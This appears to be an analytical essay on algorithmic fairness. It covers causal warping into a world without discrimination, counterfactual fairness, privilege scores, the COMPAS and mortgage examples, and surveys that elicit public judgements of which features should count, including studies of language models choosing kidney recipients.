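Bothmann and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 simulated datasets for which they knew the true graph. The average gap between men's and women's predicted risk was 11.2 percentage points before warping and close to zero afterwards. The method was also fairly good at identifying the people whom discrimination affected most, with an average rank correlation of 0.89 between the estimated and true effects. However, they built the simulated FiND world by giving women the men's distributions. The test shows that the method can estimate that world, but doesn't address whether it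 is the right one to estimate.

### Rank as a measure of effort

The economist John Roemer compared people in a similar way in *Equality of Opportunity* (1998). He sorted people into types according to circumstances they are not responsible for, such as their parents' education, and measured a person's effort by their rank within their type. Suppose steelworkers who smoke typically do so for 30 years and professors who smoke typically do so for 10. A steelworker who smoked for 30 years and a professor who smoked for 10 each rank in the middle of their type, so Roemer would hold them equally responsible. He reasoned that a type's typical behaviour is itself a circumstance, which none of its members chose. Heidari and colleagues' luck-egalitarian condition uses the same idea.

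Roemer's argument works only if the types are defined by all the circumstances that matter, because the effects of any omitted circumstance are counted as effort. The credit example corrects for sex and takes account of age, but nothing else. If Clara ranks high among women because her parents gave her money, warping increases the benefit of having rich parents. Roemer could put women with rich parents into a separate type, but ten yes-or-no circumstances produce 1,024 types, many of which would have too few members to rank.

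Preserving ranks also determines who gets the largest correction. Suppose three women have savings of 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000, and three men of the same age have 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000. Warping adds 1,000 to the first woman's savings, 4,000 to the second's and 12,000 to the third's. These corrections might be right if discrimination mostly keeps women out of the best-paid jobs. But the woman with 4,000 might have had 20,000 if an employer had not turned her away, and the records would look the same in either case. Bothmann and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can identify such individual effects, and call their aim "quasi-individual" fairness. Two people with the same warped values are therefore equals only if discrimination left everyone's rank within their group unchanged.

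### Counterfactual fairness

Kusner and colleagues, who inferred law students' knowledge from their grades, use a different standard called counterfactual fairness. It requires that a prediction about a person would have been the same if the person had belonged to another group:

P(Ŷ_A←a(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_A←a′(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

Here Ŷ is the prediction, A is the person's group, X is their recorded features, and U is the background factors that the causal model doesn't explain, such as talent or luck. The arrow means setting the group to a or a′ in the model. To check the condition for Clara, a researcher infers her U from her records, changes her sex to male in the model, and recalculates everything that sex affects, including the prediction.

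If U is a person's rank, Clara's male counterpart has the same 13,000 in savings that warping gives her. Counterfactual fairness requires the bank to make the same prediction for Clara and her male counterpart. The FiND approach does not require predictions to match across its two worlds, and Clara's estimate should fall from 12 per cent in the real world to 8 per cent in the FiND world.

Counterfactual fairness also leaves the recorded outcomes unchanged, whereas warping changes the outcomes the model learns from. A bank could satisfy counterfactual fairness by estimating a 10 per cent default risk for everyone, or by predicting real defaults from features that sex does not affect. Leininger, Rittel and Bothmann (2025) add in *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* that predictions in the FiND world satisfy counterfactual fairness, but counterfactually fair predictions can still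 differ between groups on average.

A method called fairadapt combines the two ideas by giving each person a "fair twin" from a baseline group and using ranks to work out the twin's features. In Bothmann and colleagues' simulations, fairadapt reduced the gap between men and women about as well as their own method, but it was less accurate about individuals, with a rank correlation of 0.81.

### Warping the records of defendants

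*What Is Fairness?* illustrates warping with the COMPAS data, which cover the criminal defendants whose risk scores were disputed by ProPublica and the tool's makers. The paper assumes a causal graph in which ethnicity can affect reoffending both directly and through features such as the number of prior offences. Two models are trained to predict reoffending, one on the real records and the other on warped records, in which Non-White defendants are given the values of White defendants of the same rank. The difference between the two models' estimates for a defendant is the effect of the correction.

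The estimated chance of reoffending falls by an average of 9.2 percentage points for Non-White defendants and 0.5 points for White defendants. The White average changes even though White defendants' records do not, because the second model was trained on different data. Some people's estimates rise and others fall. For one man, the correction lowers the number of prior offences from 23 to 15, and his estimated risk falls from 0.83 to 0.30. Since 15 prior offences is still a long record, the lower count probably explains only part of this drop, and the rest would come from other corrected features or from the second model.

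A judge who jails people with a risk above 0.5 would jail this man on the first estimate and release him on the second. Whether that would be right depends on why the estimates differ. If the police are quicker to arrest Non-White people for the same behaviour, some of the 23 offences reflect policing more than his conduct, and 0.83 overstates the danger he poses. The correction would then fix that error. But if discrimination in schools and jobs has made him more likely to commit crimes, 0.83 could be accurate, and releasing him would expose potential victims to that risk rather than 0.30.

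Warping removes both kinds of effect at once, so the judge cannot tell from the second estimate how dangerous the man is. Broome's distinction between claims and other reasons may help. The man could have as strong a claim to release as a White defendant with a risk of 0.30, and the danger he poses to others could still be a separate reason to detain him.

### Conflicting group measures

COMPAS passed one measure of group fairness and failed another, like the teacher's grades in Loi and colleagues' example. Alexandra Chouldechova, and separately Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, published proofs in 2017 that such conflicts are usually unavoidable. Suppose a bank considers 100 applicants from the north of a country and 100 from the south.

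| | Would repay | Of these, get a loan | Would default | Of these, get a loan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 60 | 48 | 40 | 12 |
| South | 30 | 24 | 70 | 6 |

In both regions, 80 per cent of the people who would repay get a loan, and borrowers repay 80 per cent of the loans. But among people who would default, the bank lends to 30 per cent of northerners and only 9 per cent of southerners. It cannot make these two rates equal without making the regions differ on one of the first two measures. The conflict disappears only if the bank predicts perfectly or if the regions have the same base rate (the share of people who would repay).

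Leininger and colleagues prove that the conflict also disappears in the FiND world. The protected attribute has no effect on features or outcomes in that world, so base rates are equal. A model trained on FiND data therefore satisfies demographic parity (also called statistical parity), equalised odds and predictive parity at the same time.

They then checked how close warped data come to this, first in 25 simulations of a credit example and then on 2022 home loan applications from Wisconsin. The table shows the gaps between groups, in percentage points. A false positive is a person for whom the model wrongly predicts the outcome coded as 1, and a false negative is a person for whom it wrongly predicts the other outcome.

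| Data | Positive predictions | False positive rate | False negative rate | Correct positive predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, real world | 17.5 | 21.8 | 4.6 | 1.4 |
| Simulation, FiND world | 1.3 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| Simulation, warped | 1.8 | 3.6 | 2.6 | 2.9 |
| Wisconsin, real world | 19.1 | 16.0 | 17.7 | 10.9 |
| Wisconsin, warped | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 2.5 |

Warping greatly reduced almost all the gaps, although the last one in the simulation was slightly larger afterwards. The models ranked people about equally well in each world. On a standard measure where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1, they scored 0.716 on the real Wisconsin data and 0.713 on the warped data.

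Much of this follows from the assumptions. Equal base rates remove the obstacle to satisfying all the measures, but they aren't enough by themselves. If half the people in each region would repay, a bank could still lend mostly to good borrowers in the north and mostly to bad ones in the south. The guarantee comes from the stronger assumption that features and outcomes together are unrelated to the group. The groups are then statistically identical, so any measure that compares them will show no difference, as long as the model doesn't use the group itself.

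The proof also assumes that the attribute is unrelated to age and other background variables, since the FiND world keeps any differences that the attribute did not cause. Leininger and colleagues treat every effect of race as unjust, although they mention a variant of the FiND world that keeps paths society considers fair.

The conflict returns when the estimates are compared with real-world outcomes. If a bank gives 100 people like Clara and 100 people like David the same estimate of 8 per cent, about 12 people like Clara and 8 like David will default. People who are equals in the FiND world get equal estimates, but those estimates are less accurate for people like Clara.

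Someone also has to pay for the difference. If the bank lends Clara 8,000 at 8.7 per cent, the break-even rate for a risk of 8 per cent, it can expect to lose about 350. Society may have good reason to want the bank, its other customers or the taxpayer to bear this cost, but good results on warped data don't remove it.

In the Wisconsin data, the outcome is whether the lender approved the loan, not whether the borrower repaid it. Lenders approved 67.9 per cent of White applicants and 48.6 per cent of Black applicants. The warped model therefore estimates who would have got a loan if race had not affected lenders' decisions or applicants' finances. These estimates could help detect discrimination, but they don't show who could afford the loan.

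### Privilege scores

The same comparison between worlds can measure how much a protected attribute helps or harms one person. *Privilege Scores* defines a score as

δ = π(x) − ψ(x_F)

where π(x) is the probability of a good outcome given the person's real features and ψ(x_F) is the probability given their features in the FiND world. A negative score means that the attribute has put the person at a disadvantage.

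In an invented example, a bank estimates that Amina has a 0.30 chance of repaying a mortgage and rejects her. Her estimated chance in a world without gender effects is 0.97, so her score is −0.67. The method divides this score among the paths in the graph. Warping makes Amina more likely to have a degree in science or engineering, which accounts for −0.25, and more likely to hold a leading position, which accounts for −0.12. The remaining −0.30 comes from using a model that learned from warped data instead of real data. The bank could argue that career choices are a legitimate reason for a higher risk estimate, but this would not explain the remaining −0.30.

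For real mortgage applications in Louisiana in 2022, again with approval as the outcome, the method gave white applicants scores 0.22 higher than those of otherwise similar non-white applicants. The difference was 0.10 in Wisconsin and 0.04 in New York County. The average score for non-white applicants in Louisiana was −0.249. Loan size, loan purpose and the applicant's debt together account for −0.067 of this, so the recorded features don't explain nearly three quarters of the disadvantage.

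*Privilege Scores* suggests that the unexplained part may come from direct discrimination or from features missing from the data. These would call for very different responses, because lenders are at fault if they rejected people for their race, but if they relied on credit histories that the model lacks, the disadvantage may have arisen before anyone applied.

A second application, presented under the heading of admissions, uses data on 22,407 law students, with passing the bar exam as the outcome. Black students have an average privilege score of −0.149, of which −0.111 comes from the path through the law school entrance exam and −0.022 from the path through earlier grades. *Privilege Scores* concludes that policies for racial equality should aim to equalise entrance exam scores. This follows only if raising those scores would also raise students' chances of passing the bar. Better schools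 might raise both, while coaching for the entrance exam might raise only the scores.

### Which group sets the standard

The examples so far adjust women's values to match men's, and Non-White defendants' values to match White defendants'. Bothmann and colleagues accept that one could equally well adjust men's values to match women's, or adjust both to something in between, since any of these would remove the effect of sex. In their experiments, the choice of direction mainly shifted everyone's estimates up or down by a similar amount.

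Shifting every applicant's score by the same amount can greatly change how many loans a bank makes if it approves everyone above a fixed cutoff, but has no effect if it ranks applicants and has money for a fixed number of loans. The Wisconsin data contain about 79,400 White and 4,400 Black applicants. Raising the Black approval rate to the White rate would add roughly 840 loans, while lowering the White rate to the Black rate would remove roughly 15,300. Both policies would equalize the approval rates, but with very different consequences for borrowers and lenders. The choice of baseline also partly determines how many defendants a court jails.

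Using the better-off group as the baseline can also produce a world that could not exist. Imagine a firm with 100 men, 100 women and 100 senior posts, of which men hold 80. Warping women to men's values gives 80 women a senior post too, which would require 160 posts. Some of the men hold their posts only because the firm overlooked women, so they would not hold them in a world without gender effects. Only a baseline between the two groups, with 50 posts for each group, fits the 100 available.

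Some protected attributes, such as age, have no natural baseline. *Tuning Derivatives for Causal Fairness in Machine Learning* (2026) points out that most causal comparisons suit categories such as gender or race but are impractical for continuous attributes, which require comparisons at many points. It proposes measuring how quickly predictions change along each causal path as age changes. This avoids choosing a baseline age, such as 40, but someone still has to decide which paths are fair.

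### Checking a world nobody can observe

All these corrections depend on the causal graph, and Bothmann and colleagues admit that its correctness is an "untestable" assumption. They ran simulations in which sex affected the age at which people applied for credit, but left this arrow out of the graph used for warping. Warping reduced the gap between women's and men's predicted risk from 17.2 percentage points to 3.6, and the rest remained because the method did not correct age. With fairadapt, the remaining gap was 5.6 points. Warping with a slightly wrong graph may therefore be better than not warping, but the simulations left out only one arrow in a graph with five variables.

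A small average error can hide larger errors for individuals. *Privilege Scores* reports a similar test in which researchers left out an arrow. Warping remained almost unbiased on average, but the mean squared error of the scores rose from 0.012 to 0.017, which means the typical error for one person rose from about 11 percentage points to 13. With fairadapt, the typical error rose from about 10 points to 15. Errors of this size could easily change whether someone gets a loan.

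A bank can't compare its warped data with the true FiND world, as researchers can in a simulation, so Leininger and colleagues propose an indirect check. They train a series of models on real data, with an increasing penalty for differences between groups, and test them on the warped data. Groups do not differ in the FiND world, so a model that treats them more similarly should predict better there. If the same happens on the warped data, they conclude that the warping has worked, as they did for their Wisconsin data.

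This check seems too easy to pass. Suppose someone replaced every Black applicant's record with that of a randomly chosen White applicant. The groups would be statistically alike, models that treated them alike would do better, and the group measures in the table would agree. Yet no Black applicant's corrected record would depend on their real one. Demographic parity is a necessary feature of the FiND world, as Leininger and colleagues say, but it is not sufficient. The check can detect that a warp has left a gap between groups, but not that it has matched the wrong individuals, and those matches determine which people count as equal.

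People can also disagree about what the fair world contains. *A fairness threshold is not a portable standard* (2026) simulates audits of cities whose decisions are fair but whose outcomes cluster in certain areas for harmless reasons. Auditors who assumed a fair world in which outcomes depend only on merit declared 15.9 per cent of these cities unfair, compared with 5.3 per cent when they used the true fair world, which allows for the clusters. The measured disparities were identical in both cases, so the difference came entirely from the auditors' assumptions. A bank cannot check its assumptions against a true fair world, and two reasonable people could give it different graphs that lead it to treat different people as equal.

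### Whether a person can lose an attribute

The legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann argued in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking* (2019) that race is not a trait one could switch while leaving the rest of a person unchanged. The title refers to a comedy sketch in which Murphy, made up as a white man, gets money from a bank without being asked for collateral. In Kohler-Hausmann's view, being Black in America consists partly of how people and institutions treat someone and the position this leaves them in, so imagining all of that away changes more than one trait of the person.

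Lily Hu and Kohler-Hausmann extended this argument to causal graphs in *What's Sex Got to Do with Fair Machine Learning?* (2020). An arrow from sex to occupation implies that the two are separate and that sex helps cause occupation. But if a society's idea of a woman includes doing certain kinds of work for less pay, the arrow leads from a thing to a part of itself. Drawing it is like saying that being a bachelor causes a man to be unmarried. Deleting the arrow then makes no sense, because nothing recognisable as sex in that society would remain without its supposed effects.

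Bothmann and colleagues reply that their method never changes anyone's sex or race. It changes Clara's savings but not her sex, whereas fairadapt and counterfactual fairness require a version of her with a different sex. This answers Kohler-Hausmann's objection to imagining Clara as a man, but it does not fully answer the objection to the graph's arrows, because the method still needs a graph to determine that savings are an effect of sex and age is not.

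A defender of warping could give up the causal claim and treat the method as a rule of compensation. A bank would treat a woman who has saved more than 80 per cent of women as it treats a man who has saved more than 80 per cent of men, on the grounds that this is a reasonable response to women's position in society. It would not need to know what Clara would have saved in another world. But it would need a moral argument for each feature it corrected and for using ranks to correct it. Kohler-Hausmann might welcome this, since she thinks people cannot identify discrimination without moral judgements about how a society treats its groups.

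### When the attribute itself raises worthiness

The FiND world is meant to stop a protected attribute (PA) from making a difference, but a society may decide that the attribute should make one. *What Is Fairness?* calls this policy "PA-focus". Worthiness is then defined so that belonging to a certain group raises it. For example, many German public employers announce that they will prefer a severely disabled applicant over others with equal qualifications. Under this policy, two applicants with the same qualifications are not equals if only one of them is severely disabled, and choosing between them by lot would be unfair.

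The two policies can be hard to tell apart from outside. A bank that uses warping may lend to Clara, whose real risk is 12 per cent, and refuse a man with the same real risk. To him, it will look as though being a woman raised her worthiness. The bank can answer that it only removed an effect that should never have existed, and that the correction would shrink to nothing if sex stopped affecting people's finances. A preference under PA-focus, by contrast, can be as large as society likes and can continue after the original disadvantage has gone.

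Both policies require the bank to know an applicant's sex and to treat identical records differently because of it. American law generally bars lenders from considering sex or race, so a lender that warped each new applicant's data might break the law. This is awkward for defenders of the strict version of the FiND world, because they appeal to laws against discrimination.

*Privilege Scores* suggests using its scores to decide who qualifies for affirmative action, instead of giving every member of a group the same advantage. Amina would qualify with her score of −0.67, while a woman with a score near zero would not. This would avoid helping people whom discrimination has barely affected. But eligibility would depend on the graph, and an applicant rejected by the bank would have no practical way to show that an arrow was missing from it.

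## Asking people which features should count

Someone has to choose the causal graph, just as someone has to choose the combining function f. Bothmann and colleagues leave the definition of worthiness to society, the law or experts, but give no procedure for finding out what society thinks. Other researchers have tried to find out by asking people, either about one feature at a time or about which of two people should come first.

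### Which facts people accept

Grgić-Hlača, Gummadi and colleagues (2018), in *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, asked 576 Americans whether it was fair to base bail decisions on ten kinds of information from the COMPAS questionnaire. They recruited 196 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and another 380 who roughly matched the US population. The table shows the Mechanical Turk group's answers, except neutral ones.

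| Information about the defendant | Fair to use | Unfair to use |
|---|---|---|
| Current charges | 95% | 3% |
| Own criminal history | 94% | 3% |
| Substance abuse | 68% | 24% |
| Stability of job and housing | 62% | 29% |
| Personality | 46% | 44% |
| Attitudes to crime | 40% | 51% |
| Safety of the neighbourhood | 30% | 64% |
| Criminal history of family and friends | 26% | 67% |
| Social life and free time | 23% | 70% |
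| Education and behaviour at school | 21% | 71% |

Nearly everyone accepted the first two, but a majority rejected five of the ten. The more representative group agreed even less.

Respondents also rated each feature on eight properties, of which relevance had the strongest effect. Each extra point on a seven-point relevance scale multiplied the odds that someone would call a feature fair by 2.47, which would raise an even chance of approval to 71 per cent. The multiplier was 1.27 for how reliably one can assess the feature and 1.18 for how far people can change it by choice. Respondents were less likely to approve of a feature if they thought it was private or could trap people in a vicious cycle. Whether a feature might harm a protected group had no clear effect, although none of the ten features was race or sex itself.

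A single formula based on the eight ratings predicted 88 per cent of the verdicts in the first group and 87 per cent in the second. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues conclude that people reason about fairness in much the same way and mainly disagree about the properties of each feature, such as whether it makes someone more likely to break the terms of bail. They hope that better data could settle some of these disputes. But calling a feature "relevant for making this decision" is close to saying that the decision should depend on it. Someone who dislikes the use of school grades might rate them irrelevant for that reason, and the formula would predict the verdict just as well.

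The survey also suggests that it would be hard to construct a FiND world that the public would accept, because people are unlikely to agree on the causal graph. Respondents disagreed most about causes, especially about whether membership of a protected group causes a feature. Their agreement about this was below 0.2 on a scale from 0 (complete disagreement) to 1 (unanimity).

### From answers to a formula

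A list of acceptable features does not determine f, because it leaves open how much each feature should count. To learn the weights, Yaghini, Krause and Heidari (2019), in *A Human-in-the-loop Framework*, asked 90 Mechanical Turk workers 55 questions each about hypothetical defendants. Five questions were about which attributes may affect a decision, and any attribute a respondent rejected became part of a defendant's "circumstance". In another 25 questions, respondents chose which of two defendants deserved more leniency, and in the last 25 they chose which would benefit more from the decision each received. Earlier models of this kind separate circumstance from effort, but Yaghini and colleagues prefer "desert" to "effort", and use it to mean anything that justifies unequal outcomes.

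They assume that each respondent adds up a defendant's attributes using fixed weights. If x₁ and x₂ list the attributes of two defendants and δ lists the weights, then

P(respondent picks the first) = Φ(δ · (x₁ − x₂))

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function, which turns the gap between the two totals into a probability. A computer finds the weights that best fit each respondent's answers. On average, a felony charge had a weight of −0.46, future reoffending −0.41, being male −0.19, being under 25 0.13, and being non-white 0.11. Negative weights make a defendant less deserving of leniency. By this formula, someone with average weights who compared a man and a woman with otherwise identical records would choose the woman about 58 per cent of the time.

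Most respondents had said race was morally irrelevant, and on average they had said the same about gender, yet both affected their choices. Some respondents remarked that a biased justice system can give members of certain races more convictions, so they may have used race to correct for a misleading record, which is also the aim of warping. Asking whether race should affect a decision does not distinguish this view from a wish to favour one race.

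The weights also depend on who answers. Liberals gave being non-white an average weight of 0.16, compared with 0.01 among conservatives. The sample was 65 per cent liberal and 24 per cent conservative, and equal numbers of each would have lowered the average to about 0.09. When Yaghini and colleagues used a different statistical method to combine the same answers, previous convictions counted for much more. Two defendants could therefore be equal under one method but not the other.

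### Building a distance from comparisons

People may not reach their judgements by adding up features, so Ilvento (2019), in *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness*, makes no assumption about how they do it. Ilvento aims to construct the distance between people that Dwork and colleagues' definition requires, using the judgements of a "human fairness arbiter", a fair-minded person who knows the field. Most people find it hard to express the difference between two applicants as a number, so the method relies mainly on easier questions, such as whether Rosa is more like Ahmed or more like Beth.

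Suppose a college wants to know the distances between Rosa and eight other applicants, and will tolerate an error of 0.10.

1. The college picks Rosa as the reference point.
2. It asks the arbiter which of two applicants is more like Rosa, and repeats this with other pairs until all eight are in order of similarity to her. A standard sorting method needs at most 17 such questions.
3. It asks for numbers only for the two ends of the list. The arbiter puts the first applicant at 0.10 from Rosa and the last at 0.58.
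4. This gap is larger than 0.10, so the college splits the list in half and asks about the ends of each half. The fourth applicant is at 0.18 and the fifth at 0.50.
5. The gap within each half is now only 0.08, so the college stops. It records a distance of 0.10 for the first four applicants and 0.50 for the other four.
6. It estimates the distance between any two applicants as the difference between their distances from Rosa. This is 0.40 for two people from different halves and zero for two people from the same half.

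The arbiter had to supply only four numbers, although nine applicants form 36 pairs. The estimates are never more than 0.10 too high, but some could be much too low. Two applicants might each be 0.10 from Rosa because one has better grades and the other has worse. Their estimated distance would be zero, although they could be up to 0.20 apart. When an estimate is too low, the college may have to treat different people alike, but it still cannot treat similar people differently. The college can reduce this problem by repeating the steps with other reference points and keeping the largest estimate for each pair.

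The method assumes that the arbiter has no explicit biases and doesn't change her mind, and that any other arbiters agree with her. Ilvento suggests a check for hidden bias. The college could ask an arbiter whether sex, for example, should affect a judgement. If she says no, other arbiters could judge the same case without knowing anyone's sex. This check might have caught the respondents who called race or gender irrelevant and then gave it weight.

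### Pairs that should be treated alike

Jung, Kearns and colleagues (2019), in *An Algorithmic Framework for Fairness Elicitation*, don't use a distance measure. They showed each of 43 students 50 random pairs of defendants and asked whether the two should receive the same prediction. When a student said yes, a model that predicts reoffending had to keep its probabilities of labeling those two defendants high-risk within γ of each other. If γ is 0.1, for example, probabilities of 0.7 and 0.4 have to move at least 0.2 closer together.

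The students' constraints differed greatly in how much they raised the model's error rate. Without constraints, the model was wrong 32 per cent of the time. Some students' constraints pushed its error rate towards 50 per cent as γ approached zero, while the model could come much closer to satisfying other students' constraints with few extra errors. The number of constraints explained only part of the difference. Among students who marked about 16 pairs, the model's error rate varied by nearly eight percentage points.

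A student's judgements may also be impossible to express as worthiness. The student might want A treated like B, and B like C, but see no need to treat A like C. But if A and B have the same w, and so do B and C, then A and C must too. Jung and colleagues accept such judgements as they are. With γ at 0.1, A and C may differ by up to 0.2.

Researchers can also pool the judgements of a whole panel and let the model violate some constraints, up to a fixed total. They estimate that about a quarter of the students' 1,432 constraints accounted for all the loss of accuracy. The penalty for violating a constraint is smaller when fewer people support it, so ignoring a judgement shared by one panel member in twenty carries a tenth of the penalty for ignoring one shared by half the panel. This would be a serious flaw if that one member were the only person on the panel who had ever been a defendant.

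### Choosing who gets help

In *Who Gets What, According to Whom?* (2021), people's views on who should receive a scarce service depended on the service, as the idea of task-specific equality would suggest. Respondents disliked older people being in pain or without a home, but they favoured younger people when the choice was about survival or education. Age, criminal history and having children influenced answers most consistently across all the services, which included help during the Covid pandemic. Bernard Williams thought ill health was the proper ground for medical care, so he would presumably have objected to criminal history influencing who gets medical help.

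*Street-Level AI* (2025) describes a 2022 experiment in which 458 Mechanical Turk workers each made ten choices between homeless households. The workers fell into two groups, one favouring households with a higher risk of needing homeless services again and the other favouring those with a lower risk. Low-risk households do not necessarily benefit most from help, so this split differs from the familiar dispute between helping the worst off and helping those who would benefit most. Suppose help would cut one household's risk from 60 to 40 per cent and another's from 20 to 15 per cent. The first household needs help more and also gains more from it, even though the second would still have the lower risk.

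Seeing an algorithm's predictions changed people's choices in this experiment. Undecided participants moved towards lower-risk households, and participants who already leaned one way leaned further that way. An agency that shows people risk scores before asking what they value may therefore change the values it is trying to learn.

### Answers that change from day to day

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) studied whether people give the same answer when a question is repeated. Each of 404 people took part in three to five sessions over up to two weeks. In each session, they made 60 choices about which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney. Eight features described each patient, including the years of life a transplant would add, time on the waiting list, number of dependent children, past drinking and past violent crimes. Six of the choices appeared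 twice in every session.

On average, participants departed from their own usual answer 6 to 20 per cent of the time, depending on the choice. Each choice appeared six times, and someone answering by coin toss would depart from their usual answer about 34 per cent of the time, so the rate for the least stable choice was more than half what chance would produce. Participants were less consistent when each patient had several advantages over the other. The public could be less consistent than these 404 people, who were the most persistent of the 1,227 who passed the attention checks.

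Many participants relied on fewer features in later sessions. They may have been tired, or practice may have helped them work out what they cared about. Keswani and colleagues argue that a system should follow the later answers if people have reflected, but not if they have stopped paying attention. Researchers can rarely tell which has happened from records of choices alone, but interviews can help. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), two interviewees, when asked for their reasons, changed their minds about whether dependants matter. Another began to treat the hours a patient could work as a sign of quality of life after the transplant. Four said they needed more information to make a firm judgement.

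Some of the inconsistency may also be reasonable. Someone who thinks two patients have equal claims, or who cannot compare their claims, as with Fleisher's pianist and mathematician, can pick one on Monday and the other on Thursday without making a mistake. Researchers would be wrong to infer from Monday's answer that one patient is worthier, and could avoid doing so by letting people answer "toss a coin".

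### Giving language models the same choices

Language models seldom take this option. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) asked several models to choose which patient should get a kidney, using cases from earlier studies of people. One set of 14 choices described patients only by age, drinking and number of dependants, and each model answered the set 60 times. Like most people, the models generally preferred younger patients and lighter drinkers. Dependants caused more disagreement. Most people favoured patients with more dependants, while Claude 3.5 Haiku favoured patients with fewer. GPT-4o agreed with most people when the patients differed only in dependants, but not when they also differed in age or drinking.

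About 17 per cent of human answers went against the majority choice, while for each model the share was between 0.2 and 6 per cent. Dickerson and colleagues worry that such uniform answers hide reasonable disagreement. The comparison is slightly unfair because it sets many people against one model answering repeatedly, and a single person might be almost as consistent on easy choices. But a hospital that relied on one model would use that model's answers for every patient. Training the models on a small number of human decisions made them agree with people more often and express indecision more often. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may answer differently.

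A more recent test, *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (2026), covers 11 models and dilemmas about patients with rare diseases. All the models ranked justice above the other principles of medical ethics, such as doing good and avoiding harm. But they most often applied justice by dividing resources equally, and less often by dividing them according to need. Equal shares can be useless when patients' needs are very different. If two patients receive 50,000 each and their treatments cost 10,000 and 90,000, the first has 40,000 to spare and the second goes untreated.

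### What public agreement can justify

Even if everyone surveyed agreed, the survey would show only what people believe. The Seattle committee that judged dialysis patients by their income and marital status was made up of ordinary citizens, and a larger committee might have judged them the same way. Yaghini and colleagues accept that a simple majority should not determine the rights of a minority. They want affected people, experts and policymakers to deliberate together, perhaps with extra weight for people excluded from earlier deliberations, and with a way to overrule opinions that violate basic rights or reflect harmful stereotypes. This would be much better than a vote, but whoever overrules an opinion needs a standard that does not come from the survey, so public judgement alone cannot settle worthiness.

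The studies have also mostly left out the people the decisions affect. Jung and colleagues acknowledge that the students who judged defendants were not defendants themselves, and suggest asking prison inmates instead. Only 9 per cent of Yaghini and colleagues' respondents were African American. The kidney choices came from members of the public, whose views may differ from those of doctors or patients on the waiting list.

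Defenders of participation can reply that someone's values will shape the decision anyway. Tajouri and Tsoukiàs (2024), in *Subjective fairness in algorithmic decision-support*, point out that the organisations that control the data usually choose what a system should maximise. When these organisations call that goal merit, their own aims can pass for a neutral standard, while the people who live with the results have the least power to object. Tajouri and Tsoukiàs would therefore let affected people judge whether their treatment is fair. They also cite research in which participants reacted better to an outcome if they could express their opinions first. This second argument is weaker, because a bank could listen to every applicant and change nothing, and applicants who feel better about a refusal may still deserve the loan.

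Another defence is that people often recognise unfairness in a particular case even if they cannot state a general rule. Ilvento adds that people who disagree about two real applicants have something specific to discuss, and may resolve it more easily than a dispute about principles. Arbiters might also agree with one another even though no program can reproduce their judgements from the recorded features. Ilvento would treat this as a possible reason to keep humans involved in the decision, and a designer working alone might never discover it.

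The evidence supports using public judgement to challenge the use of a feature more than to set exact weights. If 71 per cent of people think school records should not be used in a bail decision, a court that uses them owes the public an explanation. A weight of 0.11 instead of 0.09 is much harder to defend when the figure depends on the political balance of the sample and some people would answer differently if asked again next week.

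### Where the law has already decided

Anti-discrimination laws restrict the use of some features, such as race and sex, whatever survey respondents would prefer. The European Union's AI Act has gone further since February 2025 by prohibiting AI systems that use only profiling or an assessment of personality traits to predict whether a person will commit a crime. In the bail survey, 46 per cent of the Mechanical Turk group thought it fair to consider personality and 44 per cent thought it unfair, so public opinion would have given a court almost no guidance on that feature.

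Defenders of participation need not object to such limits, because elected representatives approved the Act and voters can replace those representatives. But the word "solely" leaves much of f undecided. The ban does not cover systems that support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective and verifiable facts linked to the crime. It also does not specify how much weight a judge should give a previous conviction, or whether two defendants with the same convictions but different personalities count as equal.
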